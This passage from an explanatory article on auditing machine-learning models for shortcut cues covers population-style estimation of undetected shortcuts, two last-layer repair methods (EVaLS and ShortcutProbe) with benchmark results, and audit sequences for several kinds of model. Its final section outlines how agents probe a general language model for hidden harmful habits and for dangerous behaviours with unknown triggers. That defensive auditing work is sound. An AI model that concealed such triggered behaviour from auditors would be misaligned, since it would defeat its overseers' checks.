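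A real auditor wouldn't know that there were 20 shortcuts, but could estimate the number from the overlap between the two routes, as biologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two catches. If the search finds both kinds of shortcut equally well, the two routes have about 3.04 shortcuts in common, and the estimate is $7.6 \times 8 / 3.04 = 20$. If the search finds mostly familiar cues, the overlap is 5.7 and the estimate is only 10.7. A large overlap can therefore mean that few shortcuts remain to be found, or that both routes tend to find the same ones.

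The example also shows where to spend another expert hour. Adding a real shortcut to the list raises its chance of detection from 40% to 97%, a gain of 0.57 shortcuts. Suppose that an hour spent on the search would instead raise its detection rate from 40% to 43%. With the original list of 8, that gains $0.03 \times (12 + 8 \times 0.05) \approx 0.37$ shortcuts. The better choice depends on how many real shortcuts an hour of interviews adds to the list:

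| Real shortcuts added per hour | Gain from the list | Gain from the search | Better use of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.37 | list |
| 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.37 | either |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.37 | search |

The first conversation with the technicians who stamp the X-rays might add several cues. By the fifth, they may be repeating themselves, and the auditor should move to the search. Cues that the model doesn't use add nothing to the gain, and each one could produce a false alarm. The calculation also treats all shortcuts as equally harmful, so an auditor may reasonably spend longer on a rare cue that could injure someone.

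### Repairing a model without naming the cue

A developer might prefer to repair the model without finding out which cue is at fault. Of the five repair methods that Delzer and Bender compared, only one worked without labels showing which images carry the cue. Two newer methods use the model's errors and confidence instead of these labels.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, introduced EVaLS, which they also presented at a workshop in 2025. It relies on the fact that a model tends to do worst on images that break its shortcut:

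1. Divide the validation images at random into two parts.
2. In the first part, measure the model's error (its loss) on every image. From each class, take the $k$ images with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest. For waterbirds, the high-loss images should include many birds on land, and the low-loss ones should mostly show birds on water.
3. Retrain only the network's last layer on these images.
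4. Use EIIL to divide the second part into groups in which the shortcut works to different degrees.
5. Repeat the retraining with different values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the version with the highest accuracy on its worst group from step 4.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) tries to isolate the shortcut inside the network. It compares images of waterbirds that the model classifies correctly with images of landbirds that it misclassifies as "waterbird". The feature these two groups share is unlikely to be the bird, so it may be the water.

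The method learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix $A$, and keeps only the part of an image's internal features $v$ that lies along them:

$$s = A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}v.$$

It chooses $A$ so that $s$ stays close to $v$ and the last layer still predicts "waterbird" from $s$ alone for both kinds of image. It then retrains the last layer to predict correctly from the full features but poorly from $s$.

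This table shows accuracy on the worst group before and after repair. The two methods started from different models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

| Task and cue | EVaLS | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, background | 66.4% to 88.4% | 80.3% to 90.8% |
| Blond hair, sex | 47.4% to 85.3% | 45.6% to 83.4% |
| Cars, background and a nearby object | 18.7% to 82.1% | – |
| Chest X-rays, race and sex | – | 22.0% to 75.0% |
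| Toxic comments, mentions of identity groups | – | 58.5% to 79.9% |

The bird results probably overstate what either method would achieve on ordinary data. Only 5% of waterbirds in the training set are on land, compared with half in the validation set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that related methods succeed mainly because the images used for retraining are better balanced than the training set. The hair-colour results are more convincing because men make up about 6% of the blond people in both sets.

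Comparisons between repair methods can also hide a need for group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selected the best version of every method by its accuracy on the worst group, even for methods designed to work without group labels. A developer without those labels could not select versions this way.

Both repairs take little computing. On the bird photographs, ShortcutProbe took 210 seconds, while a method that retrains the whole network took 1,440. However, ShortcutProbe lowered average accuracy on chest X-rays from 90.8% to 79.0%, and EVaLS lowered it on hair colour from 95.5% to 89.4%.

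Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested EVaLS on a model with a cue that the developer didn't know about. The task was to tell vehicles from animals, but each picture also contained either a digit or a piece of clothing, which was the known cue, coloured red or green, which was the unknown cue. When colour agreed with the label 95% of the time, the original model got 36.8% of its worst group right. A repair that used labels for the known cue raised this to 42.7%. EVaLS raised it to 51.2% without any cue labels, but the repaired model was still wrong on almost half of its worst group.

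After such a repair, we may still not know which cue the model used, whether using it was justified, or how much the model still relies on it. Ghaznavi and colleagues say that EVaLS does not identify spurious attributes. ShortcutProbe helps somewhat, because a person can look at the images that best match each learned direction. These images showed land and water for birds, and men and women for hair colour. But Zheng and colleagues found that penalising random directions also improved a model somewhat, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the learned directions represent a shortcut.

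Both methods also need counterexamples. Without any untagged young hands among the films, EVaLS would select films that are difficult for other reasons.

An auditor can still use a repair to look for clues by inspecting the images whose answers change most between the original and repaired models. Running the list tests on both models also shows which listed cues the repair affected.

### Sequences for three kinds of model

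The following sequences draw on tests of the separate methods, not on trials of each sequence as a whole.

**A medical image classifier with good domain rules.** For the bone-age model, the auditor should start with the list, since insertion can detect the tag even if there are no counterexamples:

1. Read the files' metadata and count how often each recorded feature occurs in each age class. Add the suspicious ones to the list.
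2. Insert the tag and other listed cues, both singly and together. Use matched groups for the scanner and anything else that nobody can edit.
3. Test the model on X-rays from a hospital that uses its tags differently, and look for groups of errors there.
4. Cluster the attribution maps for each class. Open the largest cluster as well as the unusual ones, in case the cue is on every film.
5. Show the results to a technician as well as a radiologist, preferably people who haven't seen the list. The technician may recognise a stamp or a scanner setting that means nothing to the radiologist.
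6. Confirm new candidates on X-rays that played no part in the search, and ask the owners whether the reliance is justified.

If time runs short, the auditor can reduce the clustering in step 4 before giving up any of the list tests.

When a company uses a text classifier to filter toxic comments, its domain rules may cover only a short list of words, such as religious terms and the names of ethnic groups. The auditor can test these in an afternoon and spend most of the remaining time searching for other cues. BEE and UNMASK search in different ways, so using both should find more than running either one twice.

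Most of the work comes afterwards. For each promising pattern, the auditor has to rewrite comments to remove it, then put it back and compare the two rewrites. Detecting an effect of about 7 points required about 120 examples in UNMASK's data, so 1,200 rewritten pairs would cover only about ten patterns. Moderators should then judge the confirmed patterns, because many will be insults that the company wants the filter to notice. Cues they reject go on the list for the next version of the model, which will take less work to audit.

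For a general language model, the auditor should search before using any list, because preset scenarios can distract an agent, as they did in AuditBench.

1. Let an agent investigate without preset scenarios, using large batches of varied prompts. If the weights are available, include text completion and user sampling.
2. If an earlier version exists, compare the two versions' replies to the same requests. Report rare differences separately, since a harmful habit may appear in only a few replies.
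3. Run preset scenarios, including long conversations, to catch faults such as deference that take several turns to appear.
4. Repeat every suspicious request many times, and send the same requests to a reference model. This shows whether the behaviour recurs and whether it is unusual.
5. Change one suspected cue at a time, such as the user's employer, and compare the replies.
6. For a dangerous behaviour whose trigger is still unknown, try limited-parameter fine-tuning. A positive result is a reason to return to step 1 with prompts about that behaviour.

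Repeating a tool helps little if it is weak at detecting a particular fault, so the auditor should switch tools after a few runs with no new suspicions.
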